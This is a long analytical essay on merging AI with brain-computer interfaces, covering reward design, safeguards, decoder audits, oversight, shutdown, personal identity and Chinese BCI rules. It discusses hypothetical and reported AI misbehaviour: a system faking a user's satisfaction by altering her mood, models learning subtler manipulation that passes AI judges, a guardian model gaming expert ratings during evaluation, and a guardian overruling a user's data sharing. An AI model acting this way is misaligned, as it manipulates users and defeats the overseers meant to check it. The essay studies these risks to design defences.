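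An AI that keeps adapting to improve a short-term measure can work against the user's long-term goals. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". For example, a robot that helps stroke patients move an arm might learn to do most of the movement itself. The patients would complete more exercises with less effort, but they might recover less, because relearning a movement takes effort and mistakes. Nagarajan proposes experiments to look for this but has not run them.

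Existing trials would often miss harms beyond the symptom being treated. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices. Only nine had assessed quality of life before treatment, and 15 afterwards. Four studies of epilepsy implants reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, which counting seizures would not detect. The implants may not have caused these, as most of the affected patients had a history of depression or similar problems, and one controlled trial found no significant difference between real and sham stimulation.

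### Safeguards that change the result

A safeguard works in the toy case only if it makes faking a point less rewarding than helping. One option is to add an independent measure of welfare to the score, such as an assessment by a doctor who knows the patient. That measure must count for more than the user's own report, or faking is still more rewarding. This is uncomfortable because it gives less weight to what the user says about her own life.

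Another option is to turn the link down and ask her later how satisfied she is. Nagarajan recommends testing people with less assistance for a similar reason. If less than half of the faked satisfaction remains after the pause, the AI gets more reward for honest help. This would work well against a brief lift in mood, but not if the stimulation had changed her permanently.

Auditors could also look for faked points and cancel them, but they would have to catch more than half. If the system also lost 4 points for each fake they caught, catching more than one in ten would be enough. But the system may learn which kinds of faking the auditors miss. When Williams's team used AI judges to filter out bad conversations during training, it helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for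 flattery and toxic language.

A limit on stimulation only partly helps. If it stops the system from using more than 4 units on the report, the user gets 3 points of welfare instead of 5. Removing the system's ability to affect the report directly would solve the toy problem completely, but a device that treats depression needs that ability.

Asking the user to confirm an action offers limited protection when the AI can also influence the user's mood. Nagarajan would have the AI act quickly when the signals are clear and little is at stake, and ask or hand back control when the signals are unclear or a mistake would be serious. That would catch many misread intentions, but not a system that put the user in an agreeable mood before asking.

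Engineers could also stop the system from learning after it leaves the laboratory. It would keep any harmful behavior it had already learned, but it couldn't learn more through trial and error on its user. Engineers would still need to recalibrate the decoder regularly, but the part that chooses what to do could stay fixed.

A ban on changing what users want would go too far. Someone with depression may want treatment because she has stopped wanting anything. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes this point about recommender systems, and proposes that they learn which changes in their preferences users would accept. Ruth could state some of the changes she would accept before the implant is active. If the system had to guess the rest from little data, it could impose on her a false picture of who she is, a danger that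 *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises for language models.

Honesty wouldn't be enough either. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that people can lose agency without being misled. Ruth's system could truthfully report every decision it made for her, and she could still lose the habit of deciding for herself.

### The objection that nobody can write to the brain this well

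An engineer might reply that nobody can write to the brain in the way these fears assume. Existing stimulation can ease a tremor or make someone see a spot of light, but it cannot insert a belief. Many devices have little or no ability to stimulate. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2020 survey that lists 3,072 reading channels and no stimulation channels for Neuralink's device. No device in the survey had more than 32 stimulation channels.

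This is a good reply to anyone who fears implanted beliefs, but the system in the toy case only has to change how satisfied someone says she is, which takes much less than implanting a belief. A change of mood can do that, and the 1999 case of sudden despair showed that stimulation can change moods.

An AI could also read the brain and then act through a screen or loudspeaker. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors describe two consumer headbands for sleep, FRENZ and Elemind, that already monitor EEG and respond with sound. But they acknowledge that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, and that muscle movements easily disrupt the readings. A chatbot can already learn a great deal from what people type, so there is little reason to think such a rough signal would make it much more persuasive.

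In separate studies, an AI has learned from a score based on brain signals, chatbots have learned to manipulate simulated users, and electrical current has changed people's moods. The claim that an AI would combine these to manipulate a real person is an extrapolation. The nearest thing to a real case would be an implant for depression that learned from the patient's own mood ratings when and how to stimulate the brain.

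### An AI with a duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee, a computer scientist at Yale, and two co-authors at Duke University write about "brain foundation models", large AI models that learn general patterns from many people's brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. One such model, BrainWave, learned from more than 40,000 hours of recordings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry most that users can't check how such a model interprets them. A user may never find out that the AI has misread their mood, whereas a typing mistake shows up on the screen. The AI may also act within milliseconds, before the user can stop it. Because brains adapt to the tools people use, a user might slowly become more dependent on the system or easier for it to influence. The concern about checking is overstated for cursors, since users can see where a cursor goes, but it is right about moods and half-formed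 intentions.

Patients and legal clients have a similar problem, because they can't easily judge whether a doctor or lawyer is serving them well. The law therefore gives these professionals fiduciary duties, which are obligations to act in the other person's interest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would apply three of them to brain technology:

- **Loyalty:** the system must not put profit or anyone else's interests above the user's welfare, and must disclose facts that could affect its ability to serve the user.
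- **Care:** developers must test and monitor the system, which should also support the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- **Confidentiality:** the system must expose as little brain data as possible and share it only with informed consent.

They want to build these duties into the software as well as the law. A second AI, the "guardian model", would check each action or data transfer the first one proposed, and could block it. With the robotic arm, the guardian would let the system become more responsive when it detected the brain preparing to reach, but the arm would not move until the user consciously intended it to.

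That is a sensible rule, and engineers could test whether an arm obeyed it. It is much harder to say what the guardian should do about Ruth's mood, because the guardian has no better access to her real welfare than the AI it is checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest training it on feedback from ethicists, doctors and lawyers, but admit that a model can learn to get good ratings from such experts during evaluation while pursuing something else in use. The toy case had the same problem, with Ruth giving the ratings.

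A guardian could also be overprotective, for example by refusing to share brain data with a researcher the user trusts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would prefer that it warn the user rather than overrule her, and that it pause if she seems confused or under pressure. An AI would then be deciding when she is too confused for her choice to be followed.

The proposal includes no experiments. Its most alarming factual claim is that subtle changes to a BCI's feedback can bias decisions without the user noticing. This claim appears to rest on a law-review article and a policy paper, so it is safer to treat it as a possibility than as a finding.

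The legal duty of loyalty may be more valuable than the guardian. A company chooses the score its AI tries to maximize, and the duty would give it a reason to choose a better one before any guardian had to intervene.

### Decoders that pass a safety check and then fail

No one can hold a decoder to such duties without knowing how reliable it is. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, ran three kinds of audit on existing EEG recordings. The first concerned robustness certificates, mathematical guarantees about how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. If *L* is an upper limit on the model's sensitivity and ε is the size of the input change, the output can change by at most *L* × ε.

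This guarantee can be true but too loose to be useful. Suppose a decoder gives "left hand" a score of 2.0 and "right hand" 1.5, so it outputs left. A certificate that neither score can move by more than 100 would be correct, but the output would change to right if the left score fell by 0.3 and the right score rose by 0.3.

Bindra tested a small neural network called EEGNet on recordings from nine people who had imagined one of four movements. It identified the movement 59.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Bindra then searched for the small changes to the signals that would most harm the network's performance. Moderate changes reduced accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34 per cent, but the certificate still held for all nine people.

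Two older kinds of decoder lost 24 and 33 points under the same test. Bindra takes this as evidence that the problem doesn't depend on the type of decoder. But Bindra had not certified either decoder, so the results show only that they are fragile too.

The title also makes certificates look slightly worse than they are. Bindra ran a stricter check, which tests whether the decoder's choice could change, and it certified no examples at any level of interference. A regulator who had asked for that check would have had plenty of warning.

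Ordinary interference can do similar damage. Strong random noise cut accuracy by about 31 points, though mild noise cut it by only 3.

In another audit, Bindra trained models both to classify brain signals and to preserve the original signal. Models that became better at preserving the signal's shape over time became worse at preserving its frequencies, and vice versa. Engineers therefore have to decide which features of a brain signal matter for a given use.

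The last audit was about privacy. Bindra trained a model to recognise emotions from the EEG of 15 people, then checked whether the model's internal data also revealed their identities. A second program used that data to identify the right person 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. Removing the most revealing parts of the data reduced this to about 30 per cent and hardly affected emotion recognition. These figures come from only three training runs, but the second program did no better than chance when Bindra shuffled the names, so the data probably did reveal identity.

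These results were all measured, but on scalp recordings with nobody using a device. A person moving a cursor could notice a mistake and correct it. In a closed loop, a misreading could cause the wrong stimulation, which would alter the next reading. Mistakes might then build on each other, though Bindra did not test this.

### Tampering, leaks and bad updates

Schroder's team describes how attackers who broke into a brain link could alter the stimulation or cause unwanted movements. An attacker might also cause decoding errors without touching the implant, by changing what the user sees or hears. Leaked brain data could reveal a person's health or emotions, and the person couldn't change their brain the way they could change a stolen password.

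Some of these dangers have precedents. In 2011 researchers showed that they could take over an insulin pump remotely, and others have since fooled BCIs with misleading inputs. None of the seven leading devices in the 2020 survey encrypted its data, though some may have improved since. Schroder and colleagues imagine a far worse breach that disorients millions of people and paralyses a country's infrastructure, but their scenario assumes far more users and far better stimulation than exist today.

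The paper recommends that implants check that an update is genuine and undamaged before installing it, and return to the old version if the update fails. People who only need to see the data should not be able to change the settings. Patients should be able to turn off the wireless connection, since a BCI needs it only to transfer data or change settings.

A merger would make that last protection hard to keep, because a general-purpose AI on a company's servers needs an almost constant connection. A smaller AI on the user's own device could work offline, which would be safer, but it would probably be less capable.

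A faulty update can harm many people even without an attacker. Suppose 10 million people use the same model, and an update causes severe anxiety in one in every 1,000. A trial with 30 people would have only a 3 per cent chance of including anyone affected. If every user received the update overnight, it would harm about 10,000 people. Sending it to 1 per cent of users first would harm about 100, which should be enough for someone to notice the problem before the company sent it to the rest.

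Releasing an update in stages works for harm that appears quickly, but a gradual change in what people want could easily go unnoticed until everyone had the update. The company could then restore the old software, but it could not undo the changes in brains that had adapted to the new version.

### Who did it?

Suppose a paralysed man uses a robotic arm under shared control. He steers roughly towards a cup, the AI predicts that he wants the pan of boiling water beside it, and the arm tips the water over his carer. Neither his command nor the AI's would have caused the accident alone.

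Nagarajan proposes experiments that keep the decoded brain signals the same and change only the AI's assistance. Investigators could do something similar after an accident if the man's signals were well recorded, by replaying them in a simulation without the AI. If the arm then reaches the cup, the accident would not have happened without the AI, and the company that decided how much control to give it bears much of the responsibility. If the arm still hits the pan, investigators would have to ask whether he meant to steer there or the decoder misread him. The company would probably hold the records, so investigators would need a right to see them.

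A replay is less useful if the AI has already changed the user. Suppose weeks of stimulation have made the man irritable, and he throws the water on purpose. The records would show that he gave the command. Blaming him as if the stimulation had played no part would seem harsh, but people on medication that affects their mood are still responsible for most of what they do. His responsibility depends partly on whether he knew about the effect and could have done something about it, as it does for a driver who takes a drug that causes drowsiness. If the supplier knew and didn't tell him, the supplier deserves more of the blame.

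*Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review of such devices, leaves open whether the doctor, the manufacturer or the algorithm's designer should be held responsible when an autonomous implant makes a bad decision. *From trade-offs to translation* calls for rules on shared liability and says that consenting once is not enough for a system that keeps changing after surgery.

Sharing liability is reasonable, but it can leave the injured person without compensation. The user can blame the AI, the company can blame the user's brain signals, and the doctor can blame the company's settings. An injured carer should not have to wait to be compensated until the three of them settle who is liable.

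### Whether the user can still oversee the AI

Many plans for safe AI rely on a person to approve what the system does. This approval is valuable only if the person's judgment is independent of the system. A user with a brain link is always available and can respond quickly, but an AI that acts on her brain could also influence her judgment.

Suppose an AI makes a harmful mistake in one of every 100 decisions, and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those mistakes. Then one in every 1,000 decisions is a harmful mistake that the reviewer misses. If a brain link leads the reviewer to miss every mistake the AI makes, the rate rises to one in 100, the same as with no reviewer. Something similar happened in Shi and colleagues' screen-based trials, where people who saw the model's work shared more of its mistakes. Nobody has tested whether a brain link would make this worse.

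Whether someone with a brain implant can oversee an AI depends on what the implant does. Someone who uses it only to move a cursor can oversee an AI as well as anyone with a mouse, and it would be unfair to exclude her. If the AI also supplies her information through the implant, she needs another source to check it against. If the AI adjusts her mood or attention, she shouldn't count as independent oversight of that AI, however careful she is, because it could affect both the evidence and how she judges it.

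Someone without a link to the same system should therefore have to agree to any decision with serious consequences. That person would need to see what the AI suggested and did, and when it stimulated the user's brain, but not everything it recorded from her brain. Sharing all the recordings to protect her autonomy would take away much of her mental privacy.

### Switching it off

If other safeguards fail, people expect to be able to turn an AI off. This is easy when the AI is an agent attached to an ordinary BCI, because the user can still control the cursor without it. But stopping brain stimulation can be dangerous, as it was for the Parkinson's patients who nearly died after doctors removed their implants. Even losing a device that only gives warnings can be traumatic, as it was for Rita Leggett.

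Trials are little help in predicting what would happen to someone who had used an AI for ten years to plan and remember. In the review by Haag and colleagues, eight of the 66 studies reported removing a device, and none evaluated how the devices affected patients' sense of identity.

Dependence could also protect a bad system from being shut down. Suppose a regulator discovers that the AI in 10 million brain links is steering its users, but expects a sudden shutdown to seriously harm 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 people. The regulator might reasonably leave the AI running while it looked for a gentler way to shut it down. The users' dependence would keep the AI running even if the AI did nothing to resist, and that dependence would grow the longer the regulator waited.

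Ruth herself might refuse to have the link switched off. An outsider might not be able to tell whether it has made her life much better or just made her content to keep it. Overruling her on suspicion alone would be wrong. Before the implant is activated, she could specify when she would want a pause even if she objected at the time. Some psychiatric patients already leave similar instructions for their own treatment. A short pause would be easier to justify than a permanent shutdown, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

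Engineers can make a pause safer by reducing stimulation gradually and including a simple backup that keeps essential functions working without the AI. Users could also take regular breaks from the link, where that is medically safe. If Ruth can't manage a weekend without it after the first year, she and her doctors would know while they could still do something about it.

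## Would a merged person be the same person, and one mind or two?

If Ruth couldn't manage a weekend without her link, that might be because part of her mind was now in it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what counts as part of a mind and how much a person can change and still be the same person. No experiment has settled either question, so the arguments rest mostly on imagined cases and a few unusual patients.

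### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the head. In their first example, the computer game Tetris, turning a falling piece takes about a second in the imagination but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a piece on the screen to find out whether it will fit, instead of imagining it turned. If a brain implant turned the piece, Clark and Chalmers would count that as thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the screen differently.

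Their best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto did as well, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. The notebook has four features that make it a good candidate for part of his mind:

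1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers think it is debatable whether belief requires the fourth feature, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. They also don't claim that the notebook is conscious or that Otto's experiences extend into it, so their argument doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

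Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that something can be reliably connected to a mind without being part of it. A pianist can't play a sonata without a piano, but the piano is not part of the pianist. They add that the marks in a notebook mean something only because people read them, whereas a thought has its meaning without a reader. Clark and Chalmers would ask why that difference should matter if Otto acts just as Inga does. The critics are right that connection alone is too weak a test, but the test for the notebook is stricter, since Otto must also trust it and have put the information there.

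Ruth's AI would easily have the first two features. After a few years it would probably have the third, because she would accept what it told her without checking. But it would often lack the fourth, because it can supply claims and plans that Ruth has never considered, whereas Otto chose what went into his notebook.

Under the third feature, the AI is something like an adviser while Ruth checks its suggestions, and it becomes a better candidate for part of her mind once she stops. But she is then also less likely to notice if an AI with its own aims steers her, so it could be part of her mind without serving her.

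Clark and Chalmers also think that one person's beliefs could be partly stored in another person, such as a spouse or secretary. A secretary who keeps someone's diary is still a separate person with separate goals, and the AI could likewise hold Ruth's memories and remain a separate agent. It might be reasonable to count the stored memories as Ruth's and the planning as the AI's, but a single neural network may both store the memories and do the planning, and engineers may be unable to separate the two functions.

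### Replacing neurons one at a time

A more radical merger would replace parts of the brain. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that this need not affect consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

He imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. At the end his whole brain is silicon. If this final system, which he calls Robot, has no experiences, then his experiences must have disappeared during the replacement.

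If replacing all of a person's neurons with silicon chips ended their conscious experiences, those experiences might vanish all at once, when surgeons replaced a single neuron. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature has such a sudden jump. Otherwise, the experiences would fade gradually. Halfway through, a person he calls Joe would be at a basketball game, praising the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe would be perfectly rational but wrong about nearly everything he felt. Chalmers thinks it more likely that Joe's experiences would not fade and that Robot, the version with every neuron replaced, would be conscious.

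Silicon might still produce *different* experiences, so Chalmers adds a second case. Surgeons install a silicon copy of a small part of his brain, with a switch between the copy and the original. If he saw an apple as red with the neurons and blue with the silicon, its colour would change for him whenever someone flipped the switch. But his brain would work exactly as before, so he would never notice. Chalmers considers this even harder to believe.

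Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it unsurprising that a person looking inward would miss a change in their experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way. Trying the experiment wouldn't settle the question. Chalmers expects that he would report no change and that this would be hard to dispute, but the chips guarantee the same report whether or not his experience changes, so the report isn't evidence for either side.

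Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to parts that do exactly what the old parts did, and Ruth's AI is supposed to do things her brain could not. Mogensen also points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only biological materials to have the necessary organisation. In that case, nobody could make a perfect chip, even though one would preserve consciousness.

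### Views that tie consciousness to biology

The American philosopher John Searle, whom Chalmers quotes, imagined a more frightening outcome, in which the patient slowly goes blind as the chips go in but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form the thought "I can't see", because nothing in his brain is working differently. The reply is good if thoughts depend only on how the brain works, but a critic who ties consciousness to biology could still say that the patient's experience fades without his noticing.

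In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness may depend on features of living things, such as metabolism. A neuron passes on signals and also keeps itself alive. A chip that copied only the signals would leave out the processes that keep the neuron alive, and nobody knows whether those matter for consciousness.

This disagreement matters to anyone considering replacement, but much less to someone with electrodes. Ruth still has her neurons, so on either view she remains conscious. Whether the AI at the other end of her link is also conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and that is unsettled.

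### Schneider's warning

The American philosopher Susan Schneider thinks merging could end the life of the person who chose it. Futurism quotes her as saying the project could amount to "suicide for the human mind". She gives two separate reasons in an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus.

Her first reason is that microchips might be unable to support consciousness. If so, anyone who replaced the conscious parts of their brain with chips would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves normally but feels nothing. Schneider doesn't claim to know that this would happen. She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she suspects people can eventually find out whether chips can be conscious, and her book proposes two tests.

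She also argues that the survivor, even if conscious, might be a different person. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later another for the internet, and then more and more. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

Many enthusiasts answer that a person is a pattern, like a program that can run on different computers. Schneider objects with the story of Jake Sullivan, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. A company copies Jake's mind into an android, and he expects to wake up in the new body. Instead he climbs out of the scanner, still ill, while the android starts a life of its own. Both have Jake's pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

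She suggests that a person may also need to follow a continuous path through space and time. This requirement would rule out the android but not Ruth, who never leaves her body. The story is therefore a strong objection to uploading but has little bearing on implants.

Schneider's remaining objection to Ruth's merger is that it might involve too many changes. This is harder to judge, because people change enormously between the ages of 5 and 50, and nobody says that the child has died. To count as a death, a merger would have to involve a different kind of change or a much larger one. Schneider doesn't say where the limit is, so her argument is a reason to be cautious, but not to think that any particular implant would cross it.

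### Parfit on what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit would have said that Schneider's two worries are very different. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he agrees that it is a real question whether a creature is in pain or feels nothing. But he thinks that if Ruth knows everything that will happen to her brain, body, memories and character, "Will that person be me?" is only a question about how to describe what will happen. He compares it to asking whether a stereo is still the same one after its owner replaces half the parts.

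Parfit imagines a range of operations. At one end, surgeons replace none of his cells, and he survives. At the other, they replace all of them to make a replica of Greta Garbo, who clearly isn't him. If there were always an answer to whether he survived, then somewhere in between a few cells would have to make the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe. Parfit concludes that some of these cases have no answer, and not because we are missing any facts.

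He argues that what matters instead is mostly how far a later person is linked to the earlier one by memory, intentions and character, and these links come in degrees. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each year Ruth keeps 90 per cent of the links she had the year before. After ten years she has about 35 per cent of the original ones (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and after 20 years about 12 per cent. A life can therefore be continuous from each year to the next while its beginning and end have little in common.

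A second pair of cases is relevant to the speed of a merger. In one, surgeons replace a hundredth of Parfit's brain in each of a hundred operations. In the other, they remove the whole brain before inserting identical new parts. Many people would say he survives only the gradual version. Parfit points out that the resulting person is exactly alike in both cases, and that only the order of the steps differs. He doesn't think this order can matter much in itself.

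If he is right, a slow merger isn't safer just because it is slow. Someone who loses nearly all her old aims over ten years has lost as many as someone who loses them overnight. But a slow merger does give her time to notice what is happening and stop, provided the merger hasn't changed her judgement of it.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that identity may matter even if the facts that make it up do not. A collector, for example, can love a painting without caring about any single patch of the paint that makes it up. Parfit replies that in the cases he is discussing, once we know the other facts, all that is left to decide is which words to use. But people who dread dying don't feel that they are worrying about words, and Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe. His view is probably more convincing for the cases in the middle of his range than as a general reason to stop caring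 about survival.

### Split brains

Whether or not Ruth survives, the merged system might contain one mind or two. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's halves, to control severe epilepsy. In classic experiments, researchers flashed a word so that only the right half of the brain received it. The patient said he had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left half, but his left hand could pick out the object the word named.

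Some philosophers conclude that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. Others think they still have one, since deeper connections in the brain remain and the patients act normally in daily life. A third group thinks the patients' consciousness is only partly unified, so the two halves might share an emotion but not the sight of a word. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on patients who could indicate, in words or with either hand, where an object was anywhere in their visual field, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of it.

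These patients show that a physical connection helps unite a mind. They don't tell us how much connection is needed, or whether connecting two separate minds would make them one.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are the closest real case of joined minds. They are attached at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. When the twins were two, researchers shone a light into one girl's eyes and recorded a response in the other's visual cortex, according to Big Think.

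Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, collects observers' reports. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can say what both of Krista's eyes see. Krista can taste food that Tatiana is eating, and tries to stop her eating ketchup. Each can move one of the other's limbs. They say they talk to each other in their heads.

But they also fight, have different personalities, and can sleep at different times. After a sledging accident, Krista said that she had felt the blow to Tatiana but that it hadn't hurt.

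Cochrane considers whether the twins have one consciousness, two entirely separate ones, or two that overlap. He thinks it far-fetched that they have only one. If they overlap, a single sensation would belong to both girls, as if they heard the same musical note as part of different chords. He considers overlap most likely, but only because he accepts that each conscious experience arises in a particular part of the brain, which both girls could then share. If consciousness depends on activity across the whole brain, the girls may have separate but similar experiences.

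The evidence is also limited. When Cochrane wrote, nobody had published a thorough scientific study of the twins, so he relied on documentaries and newspapers. He suggests asking them to agree silently on a number up to 1,000 and say it at the same time. It would be better to show the number to only one twin, since sisters might favour the same numbers. Success would show that the twins can communicate silently, but not that they share an experience.

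In a 2025 exchange with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, published by Mind Matters, Michael Egnor argued that the twins share senses and emotions but not intellect. He takes this to support the view that the intellect isn't material. A simpler explanation is that the band connects two sensory hubs. If it had connected the areas people use for planning, the girls might have shared more of their plans.

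### Counting minds in a merger

A person with an existing implant is best described as one subject using a tool. With a more capable AI, we need to count those who have experiences separately from those who have aims.

If Ruth's AI isn't conscious, the merged system has one subject, however tightly she is joined to it. It may still have two sets of aims, because a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything. If the AI is conscious, a narrow link would probably leave two subjects, as there seem to be with the Hogan twins. A much denser link might make the two overlap or even form one new mind, but nobody knows how dense it would have to be.

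Cochrane notes that Parfit imagined joining half of one person's brain to half of another's in a new body, and wondered whether one person's opinions would dominate. A fusion with an AI might be far less equal. If nearly all the thinking happened on the AI's side, the resulting single mind could have very few of Ruth's aims.

### Consent before the change

Ruth has to consent before she knows what being merged is like, as Rita Leggett did with her epilepsy implant. Suppose Ruth signs a contract at 40 promising to keep the link for life, and at 50 the merged Ruth wants to end it.

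In *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"* (1971), Parfit suggests that when the links between a person's earlier and later life are weak, it can make sense to speak of successive selves. The woman of 50 could use this to argue that somebody else had signed. But if courts accepted that argument freely, people could escape any debt by changing enough. Parfit allows that the law may need to decide who counts as the same person, as long as nobody thinks it has discovered a fact by doing so.

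A sensible rule would let a person consent to begin merging without binding them to continue. Parents make decisions for children who will become very different adults, but they can't sign away the adult's freedom. Ruth's power over her later self should have similar limits, whether or not the two are strictly the same person.

It is harder to say how much weight Ruth's advance instructions to pause the link should have if she objects at 50. The AI hadn't yet influenced her when she gave them, but if merging has made her a different person, the instructions are closer to a stranger's wishes.

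### When the two parts want different things

Suppose Ruth wants to sleep and the AI wants to keep working through the link. If the AI has no experiences, most philosophers would say that only Ruth's interests count, because nothing can go well or badly from the AI's point of view. A minority think that having aims might be enough to give it some moral claim.

Schneider says in *Mind design* that consciousness is central to deciding whether something is a self or a mere automaton, and that forcing a conscious AI to serve people would be akin to slavery. If she is right, Ruth's link might harm someone besides Ruth. Ruth would still have a special claim over what happens in her own body, and a conscious AI's interests, though real, wouldn't entitle it to decide for her.

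The company could also exploit the uncertainty by training the AI to say that it suffers when users disconnect, and many would stay connected out of pity. An AI's statements about its feelings are weak evidence when its maker chose the training and profits from the answer. The company also shouldn't be the one to declare that its product feels nothing.

A conscious hybrid would have at least the moral status of any other person, but being more intelligent wouldn't entitle it to a higher one. A brilliant mathematician doesn't get two votes, and someone missing half their brain has the same rights as anyone else.

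### Whether separation wrongs anyone

In 2000, surgeons in England separated the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie in a 20-hour operation. Gracie survived, but Rosie, who depended on her sister's heart, died, as everyone had expected. Doctors believed that both would die if they stayed joined, and a court allowed the operation against the parents' wishes. The case shows that separating two subjects can be justified even when one of them will die, but the justification here was the near certainty that both would die otherwise.

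Separating Ruth from the AI could wrong her even if the AI feels nothing. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the AI holds ten years of her memories, deleting them would be much more like causing amnesia than cancelling a subscription. The company could reduce the harm by returning the memories in a form she can use without the link.

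A conscious AI might lose less than Ruth, because engineers could save it and run it elsewhere. Whether the saved copy would be the same AI raises Jake Sullivan's problem again. On Parfit's view, the answer would matter less than whether the copy kept the AI's memories and aims. But some of those memories might be Ruth's private thoughts, and she would have good reason to object to the AI taking them.

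## Which rules apply and what they leave open

If an AI could leave with Ruth's private thoughts, she would want a law that let her stop it, but no country has a law written for merged minds. Existing rules for medical devices, research, personal data and AI would each cover part of a link like hers. The texts of these rules are good evidence of what lawmakers want, but only a court case or a fine shows that anyone has to obey them.

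### China's 2024 guidelines

In December 2023, an official Chinese subcommittee on AI ethics finished a set of guidelines for BCI research. The subcommittee belongs to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which answers to a Communist Party commission, according to CSET's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), an English translation of the guidelines. The science ministry published the guidelines on 2 February 2024, and its notice offers them to researchers "for reference" (参考使用). They are not binding and carry no penalties of their own.

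The subcommittee wants research to concentrate on restoring lost functions. It encourages work on attention, sleep and memory in healthy people only "to a certain extent", under strict rules and with clear benefits. It says researchers should strictly control anything that might cause addiction and any use of BCIs to compete for school places or jobs. It also says people without a BCI should not face discrimination.

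In the most important sentence of the Chinese text, the subcommittee says researchers should avoid letting BCIs replace or weaken human judgement until augmentative BCIs have been fully shown to be better than humans and accepted by society. Researchers should also avoid work that blurs or clearly interferes with people's autonomy and self-awareness.

The English versions differ on what the condition applies to. CSET's version applies it only to human judgement, so blurring someone's self-awareness is always to be avoided. *Ethical Guideline for Brain-Computer Interface Released* (Zhong, 2024) includes only the part about judgement, with the condition. A Global Times report, republished by Visit Beijing as *China rolls out ethical guideline for brain-computer interfaces research* (2024), applies the condition to both parts. This best fits the Chinese word order, in which the condition comes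 before two parallel clauses, although the second clause could be read as standing alone.

On this wider reading, researchers could one day blur a person's sense of self without violating the sentence, provided the technology had proved superior and society had agreed. The subcommittee doesn't say what the technology would have to be better at, or who would decide whether society had agreed.

The condition is also an odd way to protect autonomy. Adults may refuse good medical advice, because their right to decide doesn't depend on deciding well. Under this condition, the case for human judgement weakens as machines improve, which is when people are most likely to need it.

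Still, the drafters may only have meant "not until we know more", and the sentence is hardly a plan to abolish human judgement. Researchers working on augmentation must also follow the rules for non-invasive medical BCIs, which require them to respect autonomy and strictly control research that intervenes in people's thinking. Those rules have no such condition.

The Chinese text describes augmentative BCIs as "generally" (一般) non-invasive, so an implant for a healthy person would be unusual but still fit the definition. CSET's translation leaves out "generally", so such an implant seems to fall outside the definition. However, the subcommittee wrote no separate rules for these implants, and the section on augmentation refers researchers only to the rules for non-invasive devices.

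Participants may leave a study at any stage without conditions, and researchers must ask for consent again if they discover new risks. When a study ends, doctors decide whether to remove the implant, based on the patient's condition. The guidelines don't require anyone to pay for maintaining an implant that a participant wants to keep, so they would not have solved Rita Leggett's problem.

### Chinese rules with legal force

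Ten bodies issued binding rules on ethics reviews, which took effect on 1 December 2023 and are available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). An organisation doing sensitive research in medicine or AI needs an ethics committee of at least seven people. Seven kinds of project also need approval from a panel of at least five outside experts.

Two of the seven are relevant here: clinical studies of invasive BCIs for neurological and mental illness, and the development of "human-computer fusion systems" that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental states or health. The Chinese word for fusion is 融合, the strong term that the State Council avoided for people and machines in its 2017 plan. Officials use it here for systems they want to monitor.

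The ethics committee must check such a project about every six months. If the risks change significantly, both the committee and the outside panel must review it again. Organisations that skip a required review face penalties, and in serious cases criminal charges. But the rules don't define "strong effect", and the committee that decides whether a project is on the list usually belongs to the organisation that wants to run it.

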